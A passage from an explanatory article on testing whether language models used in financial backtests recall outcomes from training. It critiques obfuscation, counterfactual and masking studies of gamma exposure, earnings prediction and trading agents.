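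| Downgrades, placeholders | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Downgrades, neutered | 5.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Returns, placeholders | 1.95 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.36 | −0.07 |
| Returns, neutered | 1.95 | 1.88 | 2.51 | 2.40 | −0.04 |

If the assumptions hold, recall added about half a point to the downgrade slope and nothing to the return slope. The separate estimates are so imprecise that the half point could easily be due to chance. Most of the named version's advantage in downgrades therefore seems to come from evidence that obfuscation removed. The return data are usable despite the shift between periods because the slopes of both versions rose by similar amounts after the cutoff.

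The same calculation on Glasserman and Lin's daily returns gives conflicting results. For S&P 500 companies, the difference between the gaps is +3.1 basis points, which could mean that recall helped a little. For companies of all sizes, it is −11.1 basis points, about twice its standard error if the two periods are independent. Helpful recall can't produce a negative figure, so this may be chance, or the distraction effect may have been stronger before the cutoff. Glasserman and Lin favour the second explanation because they think most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. If so, the calculation captures the combined effect of everything the model learned from later text, whether it helped or hurt. A backtester wants to remove that whole effect, but the calculation then no longer measures how often the model recalled an outcome.

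In finance, the named and obfuscated versions can be matched exactly, but the periods before and after a cutoff always differ in other ways too. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by controlling what the models had seen. They took 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for specifying how a computer system should behave, and split them at random into two halves. For each of two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B, they trained one copy on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They then replaced the names in the tasks with random strings and compared how much performance fell on familiar and new tasks.

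On new tasks, where training had given the models nothing to remember, renaming still lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points and Gemma's by 1.3. A tester who looked only at familiar tasks would have wrongly attributed this part of the drop to memory. Renaming also removed only about half of the models' gain from training on a task, measured by the probability they gave to the correct text. The other half remained, so comparing the drops caused by renaming would have missed it.

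Bisharat and colleagues also found that the scoring rule can itself lower scores after renaming. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28% to 18%, mainly because the grader required exact names that were missing from most of the task descriptions. When they graded the specifications by the behaviour they described, the drop was only about 3 percentage points.

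## A worked case in anonymised options data

Options data look easier to anonymise than earnings calls, because the rule connecting dealers' positions with their trades is the same for every fund and date. If a model still applies the rule without the fund's name and the date, the fourth premise implies that it is reasoning from the numbers. Regan and Xie drew this conclusion in December 2025, in the conference paper that introduced the term "obfuscation testing" to finance. They extended the work in a journal article, *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* (2026).

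### How hedging feeds back into prices

Suppose a dealer has sold call options on 100,000 shares, each with a delta of 0.50, and holds 50,000 shares to offset the risk. If gamma is 0.02, a $1 rise in the share price lifts the delta to 0.52, and the dealer has to buy another 2,000 shares. The size of the trade is

ΔH = N × Γ × ΔS

where N is the number of shares the options cover, Γ the gamma and ΔS the price change. After a $1 fall, the dealer sells 2,000 shares.

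*Beta-Dependent Gamma Feedback and Endogenous Volatility Amplification in Option Markets* (2025) adds the effect of these trades on the price. If buying 2,000 shares pushes the price up by another 10 cents, the dealer has to buy 200 more, which adds another cent, and so on. The original $1 rise grows to 1/(1 − 0.1), or about $1.11. A dealer who had bought the options would sell as the price rose, shrinking the rise to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about $0.91.

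Regan and Xie's formula for gamma exposure (GEX), given earlier, adds up these positions across all of a fund's options, with calls as positive and puts as negative. The number of open contracts doesn't show who bought and who sold, so the formula assumes that customers sell calls to dealers and buy puts from them. If the calls come to $30 billion and the puts to $50 billion, GEX is −$20 billion and the dealers count as short gamma. The flip point is the fund price at which GEX would change sign.

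Dealers' real positions can differ from this estimate. The exchange Cboe records who is on each side of every S&P 500 index option trade. Xu (2023), in *Volatility Insights*, used these records to show that on 15 August 2023, when more than 100,000 contracts changed hands in one put, market makers ended the day short only about 3,000. Their average gamma in same-day options was small and positive. Quantpedia's *Do S&P500 0DTEs Options Increase Market Volatility?* summarises a paper by Greg Adams and colleagues, who also found that market makers held positive gamma on expiry days and that their hedging dampened volatility. These findings concern options on the index, while Regan and Xie studied the fund SPY, but the findings still make it doubtful that dealers were short gamma throughout 2024, as the formula implied.

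### What the model received

Regan and Xie used end-of-day SPY option data for 242 trading days in 2024. They obfuscated the data in five steps:

1. Replace dates with relative labels, so that "2024-01-16" becomes "Day T+0".
2. Replace "SPY" with "INDEX_1".
3. Delete market events, such as a Federal Reserve meeting.
4. Delete descriptions of volatility, such as "VIX at 14".
5. Delete weekdays and labels for expiry days.

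They kept the net gamma exposure, its split between calls and puts, the fund's price, the flip point, the order of the days, and percentages showing how concentrated the positions were.

The model looked for three patterns. In *gamma positioning*, dealers who are short gamma amplify price moves. In *stock pinning*, hedging draws the price towards a strike with many open contracts. *Stock Price Clustering on Option Expiration Dates* (Ni, Pearson and Poteshman, 2004) gives this pattern some support, finding that share prices cluster at strike prices on expiry days, partly because of dealers' hedging. In *0DTE hedging*, options with zero days to expiry force dealers to rebalance quickly.

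For each pattern, the model had to state who was under a constraint, whom it affected and what the constraint forced them to do. It also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 60 counted as a detection. The main prompt contained the figures and the question "Do you detect any structural market mechanics?" The model could answer that it found none. A second, leading prompt added labels such as "NEGATIVE_GAMMA" and hints from a rule-based detector, and its question was which patterns the model saw.

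With the neutral prompt, the model detected gamma positioning on 69.4% of days, stock pinning on 67.4% and 0DTE hedging on 77.7%, an average of 71.5%. With the leading prompt, it detected all three every day.

Regan and Xie see signs of structural reasoning in these results. The model found the hedging constraint without seeing a date or ticker, and at similar rates under three descriptions of it. By their count, it identified the actors and the mechanism correctly in every detection, and 91.2% of its predictions came true. The detection rate stayed between 68% and 74% in every quarter, while the profit from trading on the pattern fell from 16 basis points to zero. They infer that the model was identifying a mechanism, not just picking profitable patterns.

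### A sample without negative cases

By Regan and Xie's measure, gamma exposure was negative on all 242 days, ranging from −$4.75 billion to −$40.69 billion. A program that always answered "dealers are short gamma" would therefore have scored 100% without reading any data.

They compare the 71.5% with 50%, which they treat as the result of random guessing. But a model that ignores the figures may answer yes on any share of days, including 71.5%. A medical test that detects a disease in 71.5% of patients is useless if it also gives a positive result for 71.5% of healthy people. The equivalent check here is the false-positive rate, or how often the model reports short-gamma hedging when dealers are not short gamma. This rate can't be measured from a sample without such days.

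Regan and Xie consider the uniform sample a harder test because the model can't rely on contrasts between positive and negative periods. However, those contrasts would be the best evidence that its answers depend on the data. The steady quarterly detection rate is weak evidence for the same reason. The sign never changed, so a model that tended to answer yes regardless of the data would also have had a steady rate. The profit figures add little, because they are average returns minus trading costs, with no benchmark subtracted. The decline in profit may only mean that the fund rose more slowly later in the year.

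The 100% under the leading prompt isn't evidence either, because that prompt did not allow the model to report that it found nothing.

The similar results for the three patterns are also less reassuring than they seem. The model detected gamma positioning on 168 days and stock pinning on 163, so it reported both on at least 89 of the 242 days. But short-gamma hedging pushes prices away from a strike, while pinning requires hedging that pulls them toward it. *Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* acknowledges that pinning is stronger when dealers are long gamma. Dealers can be long at one strike and short overall, so the two answers can both be right, but Regan and Xie don't report whether the model made this distinction.

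The perfect score for explanations is also hard to interpret. As noted earlier, the sample answer in the conference paper reverses the trades of short-gamma dealers, so a strict grader using that answer as the key would have marked the correct explanation wrong.

### Did the predictions come true?

The 91.2% figure conflicts with another of the paper's tables, which lists criteria for deciding whether a prediction came true. The table below matches these criteria to the three patterns.

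| Pattern | Reported accuracy | Criterion | How often met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma positioning | 92.5% | Next-day move above 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Stock pinning | 90.4% | Price within 0.5% of the strike | No figure |
| 0DTE hedging | 90.8% | Range within the day above 1% | 21.6% |

Only 41.6% of predictions met any criterion that Regan and Xie counted. They judged a fourth criterion, that the next day's direction should match, too loose to count because 99.4% of predictions met it. The headline accuracy may still include that criterion, but they don't explain the difference.

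Even 41.6% is not evidence of success without a base rate. Regan and Xie describe a 0.3% move as about half a standard deviation. If daily returns followed a bell curve, about 62% of days would exceed that, regardless of what dealers were doing. Real returns cluster more closely around zero, so the true base rate is probably lower. Still, nothing here shows that the market moved more than usual after a detection.

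They also report that accuracy stayed at 91.2% when the number of detections rose from 519 to 726 under the leading prompt. If they scored both sets the same way, the predictions for the 207 extra cases came true about as often as the others. In that case, knowing whether the model reported a pattern under the neutral prompt would not help predict what the market would do next.

In a separate statistical test, Regan and Xie checked whether past gamma exposure helps to forecast volatility. They found a significant effect at a delay of two days (p = 0.042) but not at one, three, four or five. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 23%. The test didn't involve the language model, so it could support the hedging theory but not the claim that the model reasons. Volatility also wasn't correlated with the size of the negative exposure (r = −0.01). Regan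 and Xie interpret this as a threshold effect, in which only the sign of the exposure matters, but they had no days with positive exposure for comparison.

The journal article finds that large daily ranges were a third less common after detections than after a random sample of non-detections. Regan and Xie now say that the model detects hedging that dampens volatility, whereas the conference paper said that the same detections identified hedging that amplifies it.

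### What the model could have remembered

Whether the model had any outcomes to recall depends on its training cutoff, but the conference paper doesn't name the model. A GitHub listing whose description matches the study has tags for GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and o3, but they don't show which model produced the results.

If the model was GPT-4o mini, whose knowledge ends in October 2023 according to CIO Dive, the whole sample came after the cutoff. The model could not have remembered what happened on any of the 242 days, with or without obfuscation. Recall of the outcomes could not then explain the 71.5%, but the study would also not have tested whether obfuscation prevents recall.

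The journal article used o4-mini for its new experiments. OpenAI's *o4-mini* page gives a cutoff of 1 June 2024. If the conference paper also used that model, about five months of its sample came before the cutoff. Detection was slightly lower in the first quarter (68.2%) than in the last (73.6%), the opposite of what we would expect if recall had helped. This is weak evidence because a detection rate doesn't measure accuracy.

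A model with a later cutoff might identify the days despite the obfuscation. Regan and Xie left the fund's price in the prompt, and the journal article's example of an obfuscated record still includes a flip point of $485.00. A price near $485, together with gamma exposure in the tens of billions, points to SPY in early 2024. The software also sent the model ten dates at a time, and a run of ten consecutive prices would be nearly as distinctive as a date. Rescaling the prices would have hidden this clue. Neither paper reports a guessing test, which would have shown whether the clue mattered.

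The researchers also didn't run a named version, so we don't know whether adding "SPY" and the date would have changed any answers. The study shows only that the model often gives the hedging explanation without them.

The model may have taken that explanation from a textbook. Traders use the terms "net gamma exposure" and "flip point" mainly to discuss dealers' hedging, so a model given them in a prompt about "structural market mechanics" can describe the mechanism without using any of the figures. Such an answer would rest on background knowledge alone, so it would be neither recall nor inference, and the fourth premise omits this possibility.

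### The journal version

*Temporal Obfuscation Testing for LLM Structural Reasoning* adds the missing negative cases. In its test, o4-mini receives the daily gamma exposure for 30 trading days and must judge whether dealers faced a persistent constraint. The model found one in 81.2% of the 30-day windows from 2024 and 12.1% of those from 2020. It found none in artificial windows where the exposure often changed sign or was small, so its answers depended on the data.

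But the prompt already contained the decision rule. A window qualified if more than 70% of its days had the same sign, the average exposure exceeded $5 billion and the sign changed no more than five times. The prompt also included an explanation of how dealers hedge in each case, this time with the trades in the right direction. The model only had to count, average and compare, and a manual check of 50 answers found that it nearly always did so correctly. A short program could do the same, and Regan and Xie used one to test other thresholds without running the model again. The experiment shows that o4-mini can follow a numerical rule, but not that it can work out the hedging mechanism for itself.

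A smaller experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers removed the calculated gamma exposure and gave the model the raw data for each strike, so that it had to work out the dealers' position. It detected a pattern on 12 of 13 days, compared with 8 of the same 13 when it received the calculated figures. Regan and Xie conclude that the calculated figures leave out useful information. But with so few days, the difference could be due to chance. Even in the most favourable case, where the raw data added four detections and lost none, the two-sided p-value is 0.125. The model also explained the hedging mechanism on all 13 days, including the one when it detected no pattern, so it may give this explanation whatever the data show.

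The data in the two papers also conflict. In the journal article, the first-quarter 2024 windows that the model rejected had the same sign on only 58% of days on average, so about 12 or 13 of the 30 days must have had the opposite sign or none. The conference paper reported negative exposure on every day it covered and was missing only about 11 days that year, so gaps in its data can't explain the conflict. The journal article also gives two detection rates for 2024, 81.2% in one analysis and 100% in another.

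The size of the exposure is uncertain as well. The formula in the journal article includes an extra factor of 0.01, yet both papers report an average of about $20 billion for 2024. A 1% move in the fund would require about $200 million of hedging under the conference formula and $20 billion under the journal formula. Xu puts daily trading in S&P 500 futures at about $400 billion, so hedging would equal either 0.05% or 5% of that amount. Regan and Xie's code is public, so other researchers can check which formula produced the figures.

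### A stronger version of the test

A better test would mix days with negative and positive exposure. By the journal article's measure, exposure was mostly positive in 2020, so real examples of positive days exist. The tester could also reverse the sign on negative days, swapping the call and put figures and moving the flip point to the other side of the price to keep the numbers consistent.

The table shows how often a model with each of four habits would answer that dealers amplify price moves. The figures are idealised, and the last row assumes that press coverage of each day matched the real exposure.

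| How the model answers | Negative days | Positive days | Negative days, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Says yes at random | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Applies the rule to the sign | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognises the day and recalls the coverage | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Regan and Xie's sample covers only the first column, where three of the four models look the same. Adding real positive days separates a model that reads the sign from one that guesses, but only the reversed data separate the sign-reading model from one that remembers the day. With 120 negative and 120 positive days, the yes rates of a model that answered at random would differ between the two groups by more than about 12 percentage points only one time in twenty, provided its answers were independent. Giving each day its own prompt would make independence more likely.

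Each day should also appear in a named version with the real ticker and date. The tester could run both versions on models with training cutoffs before and after the sample. For 2024 data, GPT-4o mini could serve as the earlier model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on text through July 2025, as the later one. If adding the real ticker and date improved only the later model's answers, recall would be a likely cause. Another version could keep labels such as "net gamma exposure" but omit the numbers. A model that still described short-gamma hedging would be responding to the vocabulary.

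The test should include days with exposure near zero and score the model's explanation separately from its forecast. On those days, the textbook rule implies that hedging has little effect, so a model might predict a calm market. But Garrett DeSimone, head of quantitative research at the data firm OptionMetrics, says in *Gamma zero* that markets are most volatile when gamma is at zero. A model could therefore reason correctly about hedging and still make a wrong forecast, while one that remembered that the day was turbulent could forecast correctly without reasoning.

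## Changing the facts instead of the names

In a counterfactual or perturbation test, the tester keeps the company's name and the date but alters the evidence, as in the proposal above to flip the sign of the gamma exposure. If the answer changes accordingly, the model is using the evidence, but if it still matches what really happened, the model may be recalling the outcome.

### A profit rise turned into a fall

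Suppose that Tarnbrook Boats, the invented canoe maker, was well known, that its shares jumped after the October 2020 results, and that a model learned this in training. The tester asks whether the results are good or bad news for the shares. For the altered version, the tester swaps the figures for the two years (in millions of dollars):

| | 2019, real | 2020, real | 2019, altered | 2020, altered |
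|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 | 84 | 84 | 60 |
| Costs | 52 | 72 | 72 | 52 |
| Profit | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Profit now falls by a third instead of rising by half. The wording has to change to match, so sales "fell 29%" and the notice no longer attributes a boom in canoe sales to families being stuck at home.

A model that infers from the reported results should classify the real ones as good news and the altered ones as bad, whereas a model that recalls the jump in the shares will classify both as good. A model that always answers "good" will give the same answers as the one that recalls, so the test also needs companies whose profits and shares really fell. When the tester changes those companies' reported profits from a fall to a rise, a model that recalls the outcome will still answer "bad".

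This design can estimate the recall rate more directly than obfuscation. Suppose the tester picks only cases in which the shares moved the way the results suggested, half of them up and half down. On the real versions, the model's accuracy is again r + (1 − r)s, where r is the recall rate and s is the skill on the remaining cases. On the altered versions, the right answer is reversed, so every recalled answer is wrong and accuracy is (1 − r)s. The difference between the two accuracies is r. With the earlier figures of 40% for r and 60% for s, the model scores 76% on the real versions and 36% on the altered ones. That is a drop of 40 points, whereas perfect obfuscation would have lowered the score by only 16.

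The estimate assumes that the model uses recalled answers just as often when the figures contradict them. If it dropped the recalled answer in half of those cases and read the figures with its usual accuracy, the difference would shrink from 40 points to 28. The estimate will also be too high if the model reads altered figures less accurately than real ones.

### The dispute over anonymised accounts

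Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict from a company's accounts alone if its earnings per share would rise or fall the next year. For each company and year, they gave the model two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements. They put all the accounts into the same layout and removed company names and dates. The sample contained 150,678 cases from 15,401 companies, covering the financial years 1968 to 2021.

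The main prompt asked the model to follow an analyst's routine by describing notable changes, calculating financial ratios (stating each formula first), interpreting them and then making a prediction. In the 39,533 cases where at least three analysts had published forecasts, GPT-4 predicted the direction correctly about 60% of the time. The median analyst forecast from the month after the previous year's results was right 53% of the time.

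However, the analysts are a weak baseline. Always answering "rise" would have beaten them, because earnings rose in 55.5% of all cases and about as often in the sample with analysts. GPT-4's advantage over that answer is closer to 5 points than 7. In a sample this large, 5 points is still far too much to be luck, and it meets Lopez-Lira and colleagues' condition for detectable skill.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictions don't come from the model's memory. They had GPT-4 guess the company and year from the anonymised accounts, and tested it on earnings for 2023, after the April 2023 cutoff they give for the model. They also point out that GPT-4 did particularly well on small companies compared with a neural network trained for this task. Recall should help less with such companies. Overall, the two systems were about equally accurate, which suggests that the accounts contain enough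 information to reach 60% without memory of the outcome.

The 2023 test is the most important of these checks because it doesn't depend on how well the obfuscation worked. But it covers a single year, in which the same economic conditions affected many companies at once. It also depends on the cutoff date being right, because a model whose training text ran a few months longer could have seen quarterly results that largely revealed the direction of the annual figure.

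A failed guess doesn't rule out recall. The researchers describe removing names and dates but don't mention rescaling the amounts, and a company's exact sales and assets in a given year can be as distinctive as its name.

They also trained a neural network to predict earnings from the explanations GPT-4 wrote, and its forecasts had a 94% correlation with GPT-4's own. They infer that the explanations, especially the passages on ratios, are the basis of the forecasts. But the correlation would also be high if GPT-4 had leaned towards an answer from the start and written an explanation to fit. A better test would be to change a ratio and check whether the forecast changes.

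According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Bradford Levy found that changing the figures in financial statements reduced models' predictive accuracy to chance, and he conjectured that the models had been relying on memory. Levy's paper, *Caution Ahead* (2025), circulated from 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in June 2026. It also reports that language models are very poor at numerical reasoning, and concludes that look-ahead bias "may explain a large portion" of their success at prediction.

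A fall to chance accuracy means different things depending on how much the tester changes the figures. If every figure changes by about 1%, a company whose profit rose by half will still show a rise of about half, so an analyst's forecast should hardly change. If the model's accuracy falls to chance anyway, it may have been using the exact amounts to recognise the company, or its arithmetic may be fragile. If the changes are large enough to turn a rise in profit into a fall, the real outcome no longer follows from the altered figures, and we would expect even a model that reads the accounts carefully to fall to chance.

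The numerical weakness casts doubt on the claim that GPT-4 predicted earnings by analysing ratios, since a model that calculates badly would get many ratios wrong. But it could also explain the fall to chance without involving memory.

The two studies are compatible, because GPT-4 may have predicted some earnings from the accounts and recalled others. The results for 2023 are the best evidence that it had some skill. A tester could separate the two explanations by making small changes to accounts whose outcomes came after the model's training cutoff. If accuracy fell as much for these accounts as for older ones, recall could not be the cause of the drop.

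Later work doesn't settle the dispute. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, avoid recall by testing AI systems on earnings announcements as companies make them. The best systems explained close to 20% of the variation in share returns around the announcements, compared with 8% for standard benchmarks. This shows that AI systems can extract useful information from company reports without knowing the outcome. But explaining how shares react to an announcement is a different task from predicting next year's earnings, and the systems worked from text as well as numbers.

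The status of the original study is also unclear. Nikolaev withdrew a later version from a preprint server in February 2025, and a policy brief by Kim and colleagues on the same research has been "temporarily withdrawn for revision". Neither notice mentions an error in the findings.

### Trading agents that keep their answers

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of five trading agents, which used GPT-4o to read news and market data and decide what to trade. They chose ten well-known companies, including Apple and Tesla, and 30 dates for each between January 2022 and June 2023, before the model's cutoff. They changed or deleted events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random paths, and altered indicators such as the price-to-earnings ratio.

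They measured the effect in three ways:

- Prediction consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same after the change. It ranged from 69% for an agent called TradingAgents to 82% for one called FinMem.
- Confidence invariance is 1 minus the average change in confidence among the predictions that stayed the same. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.87.
- The input dependency score measures how far the model's probabilities moved, with zero meaning no movement. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.38.

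*Profit Mirage* presents the high consistency as proof that the agents mainly recite memorised patterns. But the figures lack a baseline, and an agent without any memory would also keep many of its answers. Suppose an agent ignores its inputs and randomly says "hold" 85% of the time, "buy" 10% and "sell" 5%. Two of its answers will agree about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05²), which is within the reported range.

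Many of the changes also leave the right answer unclear. A random price path may point the same way as the real one, and deleting one report leaves the agent with all its other information, so keeping the same prediction can be reasonable. The Tarnbrook example avoids this problem because the altered figures clearly point the other way.

The researchers didn't repeat the alterations on data from after the cutoff, which would have provided the missing baseline. They compared the agents' trading results in two periods when the Nasdaq-100 index rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in mid-2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. FinMem, the most consistent agent, had the largest drop, and TradingAgents, the least consistent, had the smallest. This is some evidence that consistency reflects memory. But the pattern doesn't hold for the Sharpe ratio, which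 fell least for QuantAgent, the second most consistent agent. Five agents are also too few for either comparison to prove much.

For their most controlled evidence of memory, they trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Familiarity with the test period therefore raised scores without improving the models' ability to forecast. However, the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o's trading decisions relied on memory.

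Li, Zeng and colleagues then used perturbation to build their own trading system, FactFin. A language model writes a trading program instead of making each decision, and a search procedure tries variations of the program. A simulator alters the market data and favours programs with low consistency, low confidence invariance and high input dependency. FactFin's consistency was 24% to 34%, compared with at least 64% for nine other systems.

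Those figures are low partly because the system selects programs by the same measures that the researchers then use to judge it. Low consistency also isn't necessarily good. A program that chose "buy", "sell" or "hold" with equal probability would have a consistency of 33%, and one that reacted to noise could do as well on this measure as one that reacted to evidence.

FactFin's returns are better evidence of its quality. From July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff, it earned more than the nine other systems on all six assets tested. On Apple shares it made 36.7%, compared with 28.1% without the simulator and a 3.4% loss from holding the shares. GPT-4o had no outcomes from that year to recall, so the simulator can't have raised the return by suppressing remembered ones. It may have helped by discarding programs that fitted the past too closely, or the gain may be luck, since the test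 covers one year and few assets.

### When altered evidence misleads

An altered case may not make economic sense. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tests whether language models can tell if a company's accounts are numerically consistent, using filings from 43 S&P 500 companies. The inserted errors include wrong arithmetic, mismatches between statements and implausible changes from year to year. A careless perturbation test can create the same errors by accident. If the tester changes only Tarnbrook's 2020 profit, from $12 million to $8 million, sales minus costs still comes to $12 million. A model that notices this may treat the $8 million as a misprint and call the results good news, without recalling anything.

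Panda also leaves out cases where the material shown to the model doesn't include the altered item. The same precaution matters here, because a model can't respond to a change that isn't in its input, and its unchanged answer would wrongly count as recall.

Swapping whole columns keeps the arithmetic right, but in a full set of accounts profit also feeds into tax, cash flow and the balance sheet, so the tester has to adjust those as well. Kim and colleagues dropped any company whose balance sheet didn't balance, and altered accounts should meet at least that standard.

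Even coherent figures may conflict with what a model knows. An analyst who read that Apple's sales had halved in 2022 would suspect a mistake, and a model may reasonably discount the figure too. If it does so because it remembers Apple's real 2022 sales, the test has still detected memory of the period, though not necessarily of the share price. But the model may instead be using background knowledge that sales at such large companies rarely halve in a year, in which case the unchanged answer isn't a sign of recall. Smaller changes reduce this problem but also make the expected answer less certain.

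Telling the model that the figures are hypothetical gives it a reason to accept them, but also changes what the test measures. A model may follow the figures in an exercise labelled hypothetical and still rely on memory in an ordinary backtest, where nothing prompts it to set its memory aside.

Weak arithmetic is easier to rule out. Levy found poor numerical reasoning in GPT-4o and other models, but the models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. A tester can still check by asking, in a separate prompt, whether Tarnbrook's profit rose or fell in the altered accounts. If the model correctly answers that it fell but still calls the results good news, poor arithmetic doesn't explain the answer. A favourable impression of the company might. Running the same test on results from after the cutoff would show how often that impression alone keeps the answer unchanged.

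## Masked tests of trading agents

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered what trading agents read but left the companies' names in place. Hiding names is harder with an agent than with a single prompt, which a tester can check before sending. An agent decides during the run what to request from tools such as a stock screener or news search, and any result can contain a real ticker or date.

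Few published trading systems deal with memory. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers, and the question applied to 16 of them. None of the 16 fully documented what its models might have remembered, and 11 did not report on it at all.

### Translating aliases in both directions

Suppose an agent knows a share only as asset_0042 and asks for its last 20 prices. The database lists the share under its real ticker, so the test software has to swap the alias for the ticker to fetch the prices. It then has to change the ticker back to asset_0042, and the dates to day numbers, before the agent sees the result. Error messages, rejected orders and the record of past trades need the same treatment.

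Tools can also reveal the outcome itself, even when names are hidden. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that for 71% of 393 forecasting questions, Google's date filter returned at least one page containing major information from after the chosen date. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple prices, which carries an old date although its table keeps growing. When they had a language model screen every search result and web page before the agent saw it, the scores of five agents fell by 25 to 37 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

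*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a check for such leaks that needs no new model calls. It replays an agent's recorded answers in a market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, the software has leaked future data. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the agent traded on the chosen days.

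### A masked market of 300 Chinese shares

Zhu and colleagues built two-way translation into KTD-FIN, the trading test they describe in *From Knowing to Doing*. The agent manages a million yuan in shares from the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China. It receives only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, so anything it writes about a company's products or finances comes from its training or is made up.

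The test has four levels of masking. "Bright" shows real tickers and dates, "stock-blind" hides the tickers, "date-blind" replaces the dates with day numbers, and "blinded" does both. Aliases stay the same within a run and change between runs. There are also three decision modes:

- In *memory-only* mode, the agent receives a list of shares and its account balance, with no market data.
- In *fixed-candidate* mode, it receives a table of prices and indicators for a short list of shares.
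- In *open-research* mode, it calls six tools, which screen the market, show or compare shares, and check its portfolio and planned orders.

### How well the mask held

Zhu and colleagues tested the mask by giving ten models the blinded output of three tools in 200 cases and asking them to identify the share and the date. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at naming shares. Its five guesses included the right one 10.2% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 1.4% for random guessing.

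That baseline is too low, because the tools also reveal which of four stock-exchange boards a share trades on. The agent needs this information because daily price limits differ between boards. If a board has n of the 300 companies, five random guesses succeed with probability 5/n, and a random case comes from that board with probability n/300. Each board therefore adds 5/300 to the overall chance of success, and the four together give 6.7%. Five of the ten models scored below this, so the price data seem to reveal little about a company's identity beyond its board.

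The dates were less well hidden. GLM-5.1 dated 16.0% of cases to within seven trading days and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. The researchers emphasise the joint rate, which requires identifying both the share and the date and never exceeded 1.5%, but an agent can profit from knowing the date alone. The CSI 300 rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, so a model that recognised those weeks could have made money by buying almost any share.

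An agent can also gather more clues than these models had. The software allows it up to 99 tool calls per trading day.

### Returns with and without names

Only Stepfun's Step-3.5-Flash traded under every combination of masking and mode, with five runs in each of ten windows of about 43 trading days. Three other models traded with tools only, both named and blinded, with three runs per window. The table gives median returns per window.

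| Model and mode | Named | Blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash, tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, fixed table | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Step-3.5-Flash, memory only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5, tools | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0, tools | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tools | −0.40% | −1.44% |

The design almost guarantees the 0.00% result. In memory-only mode, a blinded model receives only arbitrary labels, and the prompt allows it to submit no orders if it has no basis for a decision. Step-3.5-Flash held cash. Real tickers alone were enough to make it trade, but it lost money. According to the paper's introduction, the masked model made no trades in all 25 trials although it received the same numbers. This seems to describe memory-only mode, which supplies no numbers, because the masked model did trade when it had price data.

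With tools, masking slightly raised Step-3.5-Flash's return and lowered the other three models' returns by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The three drops could come from lost recall, from lost background knowledge, such as which companies are banks, or from chance. Wang found that two runs of the same agent that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, although over much longer periods.

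One of the ten windows, from February to April 2026, falls after Step-3.5-Flash's cutoff. If names had helped in the other nine windows but not in this one, that would have suggested recall, but Zhu and colleagues report only medians over all ten windows.

Masking can change an agent's behaviour much more than its returns. Claude Opus 4.7 placed no orders on 20% of days when it saw names and on 2% when it didn't, and its trading volume more than tripled when names were hidden. Wang compared 43 pairs of named and masked runs in American shares and found that names increased agents' exposure to the market. Their beta, the average percentage move in a portfolio when the market moves 1%, was 0.21 higher with names, and rose in 38 of the 43 pairs. Returns were only 1.3 points higher with names.

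### From brand stories to factor ranks

The reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave for its orders changed more visibly. With real tickers, it bought Kweichow Moutai as the "liquor leader" and Yangtze Power as a "defensive utility". When blinded, it justified its purchases by rankings, such as a 20-day return of 27.4% with low volatility. The brand and sector stories remained in the examples from date-blind runs but disappeared in those from stock-blind runs, so the ticker seems to prompt them more than the date does.

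Zhu and colleagues see this as direct evidence of memory. It does show that the model has learned what the companies do, but that is closer to the standing belief that Li and colleagues call a "brand prior" than to memory of how a share performed on a given date.

The paper's strongest example of a model remembering a specific date is an order for the chipmaker SMIC that mentions "the Oct-18 limit-up move", a rise to the maximum allowed in a day. The paper says the model could not have recovered this date from price data. But the model may have read about the move in the data it was given, since the tools return past prices and warn when a share hits its limit, and the dates are real under bright masking. The move must have happened in 2024, because 18 October 2025 was a Saturday. One test window covers 18 October 2024, and another begins on the next trading day, Monday 21 October.

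In the stock-blind examples, the model sold one anonymous share because "valuation is now elevated" and bought another for its strong "fundamental support", though it had no earnings or accounts to support either claim. These phrases look like stock-market boilerplate, so a reason that goes beyond the data isn't always a sign of recall.

### Splitting a return into its sources

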